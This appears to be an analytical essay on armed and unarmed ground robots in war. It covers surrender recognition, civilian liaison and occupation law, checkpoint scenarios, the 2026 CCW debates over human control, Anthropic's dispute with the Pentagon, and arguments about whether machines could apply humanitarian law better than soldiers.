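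Shelling might stop the squad from coming at all. ICRC's *If I can't feed you, do I have to let you go?* (2020) discusses what a captor must do when it cannot care for its prisoners. Under the Protocol, if unusual conditions of combat prevent evacuation, the captor must release the prisoners and take all feasible precautions for their safety. A silent robot can't release the men, because they have no way of knowing that they may leave.

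The operator can avoid most of this by telling the people surrendering, before the link fails, "If you hear nothing for ten minutes, walk west along the ditch with your hands up." An aerial drone on a different frequency could then meet them. Defense One reports that operators of ground robots already have to stay in frequent contact with the pilots of the drones overhead, so this would often require no extra equipment.

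### Can software recognise a surrender?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that machines can reliably recognise raised hands and laid-down weapons, and that some existing platforms already do. The legal argument behind this is sound, though limited. Article 41 requires surrendering soldiers to express their intention clearly, so the machine only has to recognise a signal. This answers the objection, which critics often raise, that a machine can't read intentions.

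There is much less evidence that a robot can recognize a surrender reliably. No public field test of a ground robot appears to report how often it misses a surrender or detects one that isn't there. Both rates matter because designers can nearly always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot encounters 400 enemy soldiers over several months, of whom 20 try to surrender.

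| Setting | Surrenders it recognises | Surrendering soldiers it misses | Fighting soldiers it wrongly spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 1 | 19 |
| Aggressive | 80% | 4 | About 4 |

On the cautious setting, half of the surrenders that the robot reports are false, and its users might soon stop believing it. The aggressive setting fixes that but misses three more people who had surrendered. A robot standing alone can use the cautious setting because a mistake would at most destroy the machine. This gives it a real advantage over a frightened infantryman, who may have only a second to decide whether an enemy with raised hands is hiding a grenade. The advantage shrinks if soldiers are relying on the robot to protect them.

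A useful test would also need harder examples than a man in daylight with both arms up. The Russians in the dugout in July 2025 put out a sign. Others might have only one working arm, hold up a message on a phone, or surrender while the man beside them keeps shooting. Soldiers too badly hurt to signal are also protected if their wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, and software that looks only for raised hands would miss them.

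## Can robots replace soldiers in dealing with civilians?

A surrendering soldier needs to communicate only one thing, but a mayor who comes to an army post may want a road reopened or a promise that nobody will shell the school on Monday. Whoever answers must be able to act on the request.

The American guide to dealing with civilians is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Civil-Military Operations* (Joint Publication 3-57, 2018). It covers everything forces do to "establish, maintain, influence, or exploit" relationships with local people and institutions, and calls this an inherent responsibility of command. A newer edition has probably replaced it, since the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* chart (March 2025) lists the publication under a slightly different title. Only holders of a military access card can open the listed version. NATO's current guide is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Civil-Military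 Cooperation* (2025).

Both documents are written as if people will do this work, but neither prohibits machines from doing it. Under the American one, liaison officers should provide "close, continuous, face-to-face communication". In a footnote, NATO defines engagement as "any form of human interaction" meant to deliver influential messages. NATO probably chose that wording to cover both a formal meeting and a chat in a market, so it is weak evidence that anyone considered robots and ruled them out.

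| Task | What it needs that a machine lacks | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Liaison with officials and aid groups | A relationship built over time, and the commander's ear | Share maps and schedules, translate |
| Meetings with local leaders | A rank the leader will accept, and personal credibility | Interpret, take notes, look up past promises |
| Negotiation over access and aid | Authority to commit the force | Compare routes and times, draft terms |
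| Warnings before an attack | Power to delay or cancel the attack | Broadcast in several languages on dangerous streets |
| Compensation claims | Authority to accept a claim and pay it | Collect photographs, retrieve its own log |

### A promise about Thursday morning

An aid group wants to take three lorries of flour across the front on Thursday between nine and noon. A major can agree to this because the major can order the gunners to hold their fire. Translation software might express the same promise in better Arabic, but without an officer's order, the gunners would still be free to shoot.

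The major could partly solve this by authorising the software to offer any of three time slots. The major would then be making the promise, just as a lieutenant who sets limits on a route has ordered any route within them. But this authorisation wouldn't cover unusual requests. If the drivers ask to bring two dialysis patients back with them, the software has to refuse or reach the major.

The rule about who may give lawful orders has little to do with this conversation, because the aid group isn't under the major's command. NATO says that relations with non-military groups cannot be compared to military command, and that these groups do not become subordinate by cooperating. The machine falls short here because it can't make binding commitments for its own side.

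A robot may also be unwelcome. NATO doctrine separates liaison staff, who coordinate with civilians, from intelligence staff, who collect information from anyone they can. A robot with a camera and a microphone does some of both, whatever its operator intends. The doctrine also warns that aid groups can be in danger if people think they are too close to the alliance, and it suggests using third parties as go-betweens, a role an army's robot can't fill.

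Software could be very useful for planning. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the American task force set up a 30-person cell that worked with the United Nations, the Haitian government and American aid officials, and helped to establish clinics and distribution points for food and water. A UN planner quoted by the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the military's planning ability was "not the most expensive part, but it is probably the most valuable". Much of that planning consists of matching requests to lorries and roads, which software does well. But the agencies also placed staff in each other's coordination centres, partly to build personal relationships, which better scheduling would not have replaced.

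Somebody must have the power to decide claims for damage. Under the American Foreign Claims Act, commissions made up of officers or defence employees settle claims from people abroad, but the Act excludes damage from combat. A farmer could claim under the Act if a supply robot knocked down the farmer's wall on a routine trip, but not if an armed robot shot through it at an enemy. In the second case, the military might still offer a payment as a gesture of sympathy.

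### Where the law names a person

The Hague Regulations and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 contain the main rules on how an army must treat civilians under its control. Only a few of these rules refer specifically to a human carrying them out.

Article 26 of the Regulations in *Hague Convention IV* (1907, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) requires "the officer in command of an attacking force" to do everything possible to warn the authorities before a bombardment, except in an assault. Additional Protocol I adds that a warning to civilians must be effective, unless circumstances do not permit one. A robot can deliver the warning. But if it plays a recording telling people in a suburb to leave by the east road, and that road is blocked, a person has to notice and either change the recording or postpone the attack.

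Flags of truce matter to civilians when two armies negotiate a pause to evacuate them. Article 32 of the Hague Regulations protects "a person" whom one side has authorised to talk to the other and who advances with a white flag. It also protects an interpreter or drummer who accompanies that person. On this wording, a robot carrying a white flag has no protection of its own, although the enemy would have good reason to spare it if it were the only channel for talks.

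The rules on taking money and goods are stricter. Article 51 allows an occupying army to collect a money contribution only under a written order and on the responsibility of a commander-in-chief. Article 52 allows it to requisition goods or services only on the authority of the local commander, only for its own needs, and in proportion to the country's resources. The army must pay in cash if possible, and otherwise give a receipt and pay as soon as it can.

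A robot that runs low on diesel outside a bakery cannot lawfully take the fuel for the baker's generator just because its software predicts a shortage. The local commander could probably approve a fixed weekly amount from a named depot in advance. Approving "whatever the software finds necessary" would be much harder to defend, because a person has to judge what the army needs and what the town can spare.

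The Fourth Geneva Convention most clearly requires a person in its rules on internment, which is detention without a criminal conviction, usually for security reasons. Article 99, reproduced in Infoplease's *Geneva Convention (IV)*, puts every place of internment under "a responsible officer" from the regular armed forces or the regular civil administration. A prisoner-of-war camp, by contrast, needs a commissioned military officer. Article 97 allows only a woman to search a woman internee. Under Article 123, only the commandant, or a responsible officer or official who replaces the commandant or has been delegated the commandant's disciplinary powers, may order disciplinary punishment.

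These rules leave many tasks open to robots. No treaty requires a human to hand out water, direct traffic or tell a family where the clinic is.

### Could robots occupy a town?

Suppose the defenders abandon a town of 20,000 people, and the other army moves in with 40 soldiers and 300 robots. The robots patrol the streets and watch the bridges.

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, an army occupies a place once it has actually brought that place under its authority, and only as far as it can make that authority felt. The article sets no minimum number of soldiers. If residents obey the commander's curfew because the army can enforce it, the town is occupied, even if most of the patrols are robots. The authority belongs to the army, which uses the robots much as it uses fences and cameras.

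The answer is less certain if all 40 soldiers stay outside the town. In a 2015 case about the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict, the European Court of Human Rights treated the physical presence of foreign troops as indispensable to occupation. In 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that an occupation can continue without a constant military presence if the state can still enforce its authority, including by making its presence felt within a reasonable time. That opinion concerned Palestinian territory that Israel had already occupied, so it doesn't settle whether an army could begin an occupation with machines alone.

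The broader view, that an army can occupy a town through robots, is better for the residents. Occupation brings duties, such as restoring public order and safety under Article 43 while respecting local law as far as possible. If occupation required human soldiers in the town, an army could control the town with robots alone and deny that it had these duties. But a robot force that only shoots at people who go outdoors has not occupied the town, because it closes the streets without governing anyone.

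Governing requires people to decide such things as whether the market may open and what to do with a burglar. American doctrine gives supreme authority in occupied territory to a military governor, defined as "the military commander or other designated person". The Joint Chiefs of Staff cite Iraq as a warning, because it had no military government between the victory in early 2003 and the arrival of an interim authority in May. The resulting vacuum let rival groups compete for control. Robots could not have decided who should run the ministries, though they might have kept looters out of some of them.

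Even unarmed machines could gain a good deal of power over residents. American doctrine lists curfews, movement restrictions, travel permits and identity cards among the ways to control a population. Software can administer all of them cheaply, but it also allows them to be abused quickly. If a boy throws a stone at a robot and the system suspends the permits of everyone in his street, that is probably a collective penalty, which Article 50 forbids. An officer who had to sign each suspension might hesitate before signing dozens of them.

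*Enabling Soldiers with Robots* (Kneram, 2012), a student paper at the U.S. Army War College, quotes a warning that robot armies could let smaller groups of people dominate larger territories and populations. For example, forty soldiers with robots could hold a town of 20,000. The requirement for a human commander does not prevent this, because one commander is enough to satisfy it.

### The car that does not stop

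The U.S. Army has checkpoint security in mind as one task for humanoid robots. Suppose the commander of an occupied town wants every car to stop at a bridge. Four soldiers wait behind concrete blocks, and a humanoid robot stands 120 metres up the road. When a car approaches at 50 kilometres an hour, the robot raises its palm, shows a red light and plays "stop" in the local language.

The driver comes from another region, speaks a different language and has the windows shut. He slows a little, decides the machine is directing somebody else, and drives past it. At that speed he will reach the soldiers in just under nine seconds.

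To the soldiers, this looks much like the start of a car bomb attack. Like the farmer who walked past the loudspeaker, the driver is not a lawful target, and Additional Protocol I requires an army to presume a person is a civilian if there is doubt. The soldiers may defend themselves against a real attack, so one of them has to decide whether this is a real attack, perhaps from the way the car speeds up or a child's face in the back window.

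More time would help the soldiers more than a better loudspeaker. Concrete blocks that forced cars down to 15 kilometres an hour would stretch the nine seconds to about 29. The robot may be most useful standing in front of the soldiers. If a car explodes beside it, the army loses a machine, so the soldiers can stop cars further away and wait longer before treating one as a threat. The robot's arms add little, because although they may help a driver recognise a raised palm, a traffic light on a pole is cheaper.

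People still have several jobs at this checkpoint:

- The commander chooses the signal, tries it out on local drivers and makes the rule known. Under Article 65 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupier's criminal rules do not take effect until it has published them in the inhabitants' own language.
- Someone decides whether an approaching car is an attack and whether to use force. An automatic barrier is easier to justify than an automatic gun, because a mistake costs a bumper instead of a life.
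- Someone handles exceptions, such as a woman in labour after curfew.
- Someone limits the robot's questions. It can film the underside of the car and translate, but Article 44 of the Hague Regulations forbids forcing inhabitants to give information about the other side's army.
- If the soldiers detain the driver or keep the car, the family needs a person who can explain the decision and reverse it.

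Most of these follow from duties that the army already has and that current machines would probably perform badly, rather than from an explicit requirement that a human be present. A robot that handled exceptions well would weaken the third, but it would still need permission to let anyone through.

### The case against armed robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

In June 2007 the U.S. Army sent three tracked robots with machine guns, called SWORDS, to Iraq. It used them for surveillance and guard duty and ended the test before they had fired a shot. In *Pandora's Box*, a student paper at the U.S. Naval War College, Army lieutenant colonel Shay (2010) argued that commanders should not use such weapons in Iraq or Afghanistan at all. Shay was writing about robots that people steered and fired remotely, so the objection applies even with a human in the loop.

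The legal argument is about what the operator can see. Insurgents in both countries wore no uniform and lived among civilians, so soldiers found it hard to tell them apart even in person. A robot's operator had only a microphone and a camera, which gave a narrower and blurrier view than the human eye. Radio signals also faded in buildings, so the operator had to stay close to the robot and watch for danger while controlling it. The need to stay close is out of date, since operators in Ukraine can sit kilometres away, but they still see the street through a camera. Shay does not consider that a soldier who isn't in danger has less reason to shoot quickly.

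The second argument comes from counterinsurgency, the effort to defeat rebels largely by winning over the population. American doctrine at the time held that soldiers often succeed by using less force and accepting more risk, and that "who wields force is also important". Shay acknowledges that this line was about preferring local police to foreign troops, but extends it to machines. On this view, an army that sends an armed robot into someone's home shows the family that it would rather risk their lives than its soldiers'. General David Petraeus, who commanded in Afghanistan, had even told troops to take off their sunglasses when they met local people.

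The third argument, about the military profession, is Shay's. He argues that soldiers have a right to inflict harm because they accept that they may be harmed themselves, and that using a robot solely to avoid that risk removes the basis for that right. Taken literally, this would also count against armour and long-range artillery. The argument is more convincing when a robot shifts the danger to civilians, as a robot with a poor camera might during a house search. At the bridge, however, the robot could make both the soldiers and the drivers safer.

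Shay also worries about the soldiers who would use these weapons. In 2006 an Army team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Only about 40 percent agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about 10 percent admitted mistreating them or damaging their property. Surveys in Iraq and Afghanistan the next year produced nearly the same results on the questions they repeated. Shay concludes that distance would make abuse easier. But these troops were mostly dealing with civilians in person, so being close to people does not guarantee respect for them either. A robot that records everything its operator does might deter some abuse.

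Shay answers three arguments in favour of armed robots:

- **Armed drones already do the same thing.** Shay replies that aircraft can reach remote targets that soldiers can't, whereas a ground robot's operator is already close enough to use a rifle. This was a good answer in 2010, but it doesn't fit a front where soldiers can barely move above ground.
- **Robots save soldiers' lives.** Shay accepts this but holds that civilians' lives matter at least as much, and that it is unethical to risk them to protect soldiers. Whether a robot increases the risk to civilians depends on how the army uses it.
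- **Robots are cheaper than soldiers.** Each robot needed its own operator, as well as people to repair it. Shay adds that savings are worthless if the army loses the population's trust.

The recommendation covers armed robots in two particular wars. Shay had no quarrel with the unarmed ones that searched tunnels and disposed of bombs.

### How would civilians react?

Shay's counterinsurgency argument depends on how Iraqis and Afghans would have reacted to armed robots, but the paper's survey figures describe American troops. Kneram thinks it quite possible that drone strikes in Pakistan strengthened the opposition and created new terrorists. This is also conjecture, and it concerns air strikes, which people may resent for reasons that don't apply to a robot at a bridge.

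The elderly woman whom a robot fetched near Lyman accepted the ride, but she was escaping a battlefield, and the robot was unarmed as far as the reports show. Her decision is weak evidence of how people would treat an occupier's tracked robot armed with a machine gun.

An army could test whether drivers understand a robot's signals before it sent robots to a real checkpoint. It could invite volunteers who speak the local languages to drive through a mock checkpoint, with a soldier signaling to half of them and a robot to the rest, and count how many stop. If 2 percent of drivers misread the soldier and 6 percent misread the robot, a trial would need around 400 drivers in each group to detect the difference reliably. On a road with 500 cars a day, those rates would mean 30 alarming approaches a day with the robot and 10 with the soldier. Resentment would be harder to measure, because volunteers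 know that the army will leave them alone after the exercise.

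## Where do governments disagree about human control?

Governments argue about human control mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, reproduced in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Under these principles, "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", and armies must operate such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

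The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, uses almost the same phrase, "a responsible human chain of command and control". It covers military AI in general, not just weapons, but it isn't legally binding.

The CCW principle and the declaration are the closest governments have come to a shared rule that command belongs to people. But the CCW principle places only weapons under a human chain of command, so it does not cover a loudspeaker that tells a private to halt. The declaration does cover software that sends soldiers over a ridge, but an army could comply by making an officer answerable for the software. Neither text settles whether the soldiers have to obey the software.

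The human chain of command has caused much less argument than control over the weapon. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots insisted in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that chains of command "will and must always be human". Israel, which disliked much of the draft under discussion, wanted to keep only the first sentence of the draft's paragraph on the chain of command. In the December 2025 version of the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), that sentence required autonomous weapons to be operated "under a responsible chain of command and control".

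### Care or control

At the expert group's session in March 2026, over 70 states backed a binding standard of human control, or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", throughout a weapon's life. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Lieber Institute commentary on the American position identifies three recurring arguments:

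- Existing law already demands human judgment where it matters, in telling civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions.
- A fixed standard would put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who don't follow it.
- Commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon remain accountable anyway.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Russia could block any CCW protocol it considered one-sided. But Russia could also allow a protocol to pass and never join it, so the American worry has some basis.

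Critics reply that a flexible standard can require almost nothing under pressure. The Lieber Institute commentary cites the reported 20-second approvals of targets from Israel's Lavender system, and calls for minimum review procedures and stricter control of high-risk functions. Pakistan made a more precise objection at the group's last session, held from 31 August to 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate pointed out that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is the ability to act. If the law requires only care, a careful commander has complied whatever the weapon then does.

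Suppose a captain studies the maps and patrol reports, finds no sign of civilians in a wood, and sends in an autonomous gun robot without a radio for six hours. In the second hour, a drone shows a family sheltering among the trees. The captain took care beforehand but can't act on the new information. In Pakistan's view, the captain should not have used a robot that nobody could stop or confine.

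Singapore objected that a duty to keep a person able to intervene throughout an operation would contradict the idea of autonomy. An air defence system may have only seconds to react, which is too short for a person to intervene usefully. Norway answered that the duty would not mean constant direct control. If the law requires a fresh judgment at some point, a person must be able to apply it to the weapon then. This is a good answer because the duty would not bind an air defence crew with no time for a second judgment, but would still bind a captain with four hours left to make one.

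The ICRC took a position between the two sides. It told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Gunners, for example, can choose where a shell lands even though they can't recall it. By the same reasoning, the captain could send the robot into the wood for ten minutes just after a drone had searched it, but probably not for six hours.

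### Moving one word

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to settle the argument by changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could be read to mean that a person must control the weapon continuously. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment by designing the system, setting its limits, planning the mission and activating it. Britain argued that direct human control is only one of the controls that armies use to comply with the law.

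Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean a machine controlling itself. Norway called even the original phrase a major concession, but was willing to accept the new word order if the surrounding paragraphs kept people in charge. Greece also preferred the original phrase, but could accept the change because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise control.

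The group kept the new order in the text it adopted on 4 September. The United States, which had refused "human control" in March, praised the result the following week. It had accepted that control was necessary, and the other side had agreed not to describe that control as "human".

Governments can still read the compromise very differently. Türkiye said a few hours before the adoption that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Bangladesh and Nigeria had warned during the debate that allowing "indirect" control must not reduce the human role to a formality.

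### Russia and China

Russia objects less to the term "human control" than the United States does. In a September meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control an important element in complying with international humanitarian law, but said each state should choose the forms and methods. Russia sees no convincing case for new bans or restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to bring large humanitarian advantages.

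The Russian and American positions have the same effect in Geneva because neither country wants binding new limits. Their domestic policies differ more. Russia's formula gives outsiders very little to check, while the United States has published a directive with definitions and senior reviews, so its promises can at least be checked.

China said less at that meeting. It welcomed the experts' report, supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a next step that every party could accept. It had been more specific in a 2022 working paper, which proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The paper listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

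If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, as the paper's wording suggests, the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy. An armed robot with a working off switch would not be banned, even if it chose every target itself. China can therefore support a ban in principle without giving up many weapons.

### What the experts agreed in September

The adopted text is a set of "elements of an instrument", which governments agreed on without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. It contains a definition, prohibitions based on existing law, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability.

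The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers intended, so it would cover a gun robot with a mode for choosing its own targets even if that mode was meant for emergencies. In den Bosch also recorded an understanding that, like the American directive, distinguishes between a particular formation chosen by people and a class of target.

The July draft had gone into more detail about control. Four of its measures appear in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026):

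- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack meets legal and ethical requirements;
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements;
- an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon.

Canada and Israel regarded control measures, such as limits on the area where a weapon operates, as tools to use where they suit the circumstances. The ICRC wanted all of the measures applied to every autonomous weapon, and pointed out that the measures set no thresholds. A commander would have to limit the area, for example, but could still choose its size.

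Early on, the chair left the limit on the number of engagements out of a revised version. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to put it back. Norway argued that the limit was a very practical safeguard, because a robot that must stop after three engagements needs a person's permission before a fourth.

The rule about a system changing its own mission seems to have disappeared on the last night. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining that it understood the rule to allow navigation and self-protection within limits a human had already authorised. The following week, France listed limits on such changes among the subjects missing from the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

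The loss matters for a robot guarding a road if its captain confines it to a 500-metre stretch and a raider drives out of the far end. Under the July draft, only a human could extend the stretch. Israel had argued that software should be able to adjust a mission within legal and technical limits set in advance, and proposed banning only changes that would violate IHL. That would suit a robot taking a detour around a crater, but it would be risky if the robot followed the raider into a village, because the software would have to judge whether its new boundary was lawful.

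The draft still included the human chain of command on 3 September, when Armenia welcomed it, according to another United Nations transcript. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted text the next week mentions accountability but not the chain of command, though the summary is short and could easily have left it out. The 2019 principle still stands either way, and India described the new elements as building on it.

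The July draft lacked two larger limits. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and to restore a rule from earlier drafts that let other autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military target, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC also found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without seriously endangering civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

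For ground robots, these two rules would matter more than the order of the words "control" and "judgment". An army could still send a robot to hunt tanks by itself, but a person would have to choose each target for any robot that fired at infantry.

### Two more years of talks

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference ran from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

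The parties instead gave the expert group another two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the group will "develop" an instrument. In 2028 the group is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The result is close to what the United States had called for in September, a mandate of several years with more time for legal and technical questions. Austria had warned at the same meeting that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

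Counts of the states on each side vary because they measure different things. The October and November figures come from the Turkish outlet A News, and the August figure from Stop Killer Robots (2026).

| Month in 2026 | What the states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| March | A binding standard of human control | Over 70 |
| August | Negotiations based on the experts' draft | Over 70, including 66 CCW parties |
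| October | A UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument | 163 |
| November | A treaty, in statements at the Review Conference | More than 95 |

The October figure is the highest partly because every UN member can vote in the General Assembly, including those outside the CCW. A state can also support negotiating "an instrument" without wanting it to be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November agreement a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that "an opportunity has been missed", according to a second A News report. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch criticised the lack of steps towards new rules. A diplomat from a country that wants a treaty told reporters the outcome was disappointing but could have been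 much worse.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the CCW for a separate process in the 1990s and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. South Africa, which wants negotiations, has warned against moving to another forum because rival processes could deepen the divisions. A treaty without the main military powers would still bind the armies that joined it and might discourage some manufacturers, but it would do little to protect soldiers trying to surrender to Russian or American robots.

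### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments argued about the law, an American company tried to set a limit by contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those terms on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon that same day to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon quickly signed a deal with a competitor, OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products.

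Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use the models that way, but said a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

Both sides had a reasonable point. A developer may know better than its customer how often a model fails, and a warning about reliability is hard to dismiss just because it comes from a supplier. But the Pentagon, unlike a company, answers to Congress and the courts. An army would also struggle if a supplier could reinterpret its terms during a war.

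Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. In June the White House hardened its position on suppliers by ordering that no company be able to disable AI that troops depend on. But the government does not seem to have broken with Anthropic completely, since by autumn the Army was reportedly testing Anduril's headset with Claude among its models.

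The dispute shows that a supplier may ask for limits stricter than the law, since IHL does not oblige a company to sell its software for every lawful purpose. But the supplier cannot make the customer accept those limits, and a limit in one company's contract does not apply to its competitors' products. The Pentagon's reaction also showed that a company can lose far more than the contract by asking.

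An "any lawful use" clause sets no limits beyond the law, and American law does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The remaining limits are mostly Pentagon policy. Human Rights Watch wrote that a January memo on military AI had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. That probably overstates the change, because the Lieber Institute commentary still treated the requirement as current policy in May. According to the same commentary, OpenAI's agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. The Pentagon can remove that limit by rewriting its directive if the agreement refers to whatever policy is in force at the time, but not if it fixes the requirements as they stood when the parties signed.

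## If robots judged better than soldiers, should humans still give the orders?

Some reasons for keeping people in charge of armed robots depend on the flaws of today's machines. A robot might mistake a family for a mortar team, for example, but engineers may build a better one. If robots ever obeyed international humanitarian law more reliably than soldiers do, keeping people in control could lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of human control would then need reasons that don't depend on how well machines perform.

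### What soldiers get wrong

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that only humans understand a battlefield well enough to use force lawfully. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), replies that these critics are comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons without fear or anger.

Heller collects studies in which soldiers and police officers performed poorly under stress. When U.S. Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep and in harsh weather, their mental performance fell more than it would have if they had been drunk. In another experiment, anxious police officers shot about one in five surrendering suspects, nearly twice the rate of calm officers. Experience may not help much, since experienced air-defence officers in a naval simulation made the same errors as trainees.

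People who are out of danger still make mistakes. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what fits an existing belief. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model, and the drone's operators discounted signs that this was a different car.

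Such errors account for much of the harm to civilians. Estimates of the share caused by soldiers misidentifying people range from about half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. The experiments tested only people, so they show how much room there is for improvement, but a robot might make different mistakes just as often.

### A truck and a field

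In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller wanted researchers to compare soldiers and machines task by task, which they reported nobody had done systematically. They sketched the method with two scenarios. In the first, an attacker sees a civilian truck full of building supplies parked where enemy forces operate. To leave it alone, the attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is for civilian use.

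Soldiers have failed at much easier tasks. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and armoured fighting vehicles destroyed. Software that never tires might well do better at the first three tasks. But the fourth depends on knowing where the truck is going, which a sharper camera can't show, because cement for a clinic looks exactly like cement for a bunker.

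The second scenario happened. American soldiers in Afghanistan saw people cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where Americans had come under attack. They opened fire, killing one person and injuring four. The victims were girls aged six to seventeen. The soldiers took them for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass, and mistook the sickles for guns. Holding guns may have contributed to the mistake. In an experiment that Trabucco and Heller cite, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

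To spare the girls, a robot would have had to recognise that they wore civilian clothes, had no military insignia, were cutting grass rather than digging a fighting position, and held sickles rather than rifles. The paper's evidence about machines is several years old, and much of it comes from outside combat. One scanner it mentions identified weapons with nearly 95 percent accuracy, but on people walking through a doorway. If a robot were 95 percent reliable at each of the four tasks, and its errors were independent, it would make at least one error in almost a fifth of such encounters. Those errors needn't lead to deaths, because a robot has no life to protect and can move closer for another look.

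A robot that a person steers can also wait, because an operator two kilometres away is in no danger from a sickle. This is therefore a much stronger argument for taking frightened soldiers out of such encounters than for taking people out of the decision. To justify leaving the decision to an autonomous robot, it would have to do better than a calm operator with a camera.

Heller doubts that the operator would help much, partly because people tend either to trust machines too readily or to ignore them. He prefers "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Like Deveraux's planning checklist, it relies on human judgment before the battle, when people would choose a lawful class of targets and test the weapon. Certification should catch a robot that confuses sickles with rifles, but not an unexpected change in the field.

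Trabucco and Heller mention a simpler safeguard, which is to let a machine choose only targets that are unquestionably military. Such a robot should leave the truck and the farmers alone, though it would also miss many real enemies.

### A company's "moral imperative"

Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, which makes the Phantom humanoid robots, goes further. In *March of the Machines*, a TIME article by Campbell (2026), he sees a "moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". LeBlanc served in the Marines for 14 years and took part in more than 300 combat missions, so he knows what soldiers risk, but he also has a financial interest in selling robots. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a reprint of the story, reports that Foundation has research contracts worth $24 million with the American armed forces, and that Eric Trump, a son of the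 president, has invested in the company and become its chief strategic adviser.

LeBlanc's interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Robots feel no fear or fatigue, and sending them would spare young soldiers from death, trauma and the stress that can lead to war crimes. But this argument is about who should be in the line of fire, and a Phantom steered by a person in a bunker would fully satisfy it.

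LeBlanc also predicts battles between machines that would turn war into "an economic conflict", and thinks this would be an improvement. But if killing soldiers no longer wore an enemy down, governments would have more reason to attack power stations and heating. LeBlanc considers such attacks preferable to firebombing people, but they would still move much of the suffering from soldiers to civilians.

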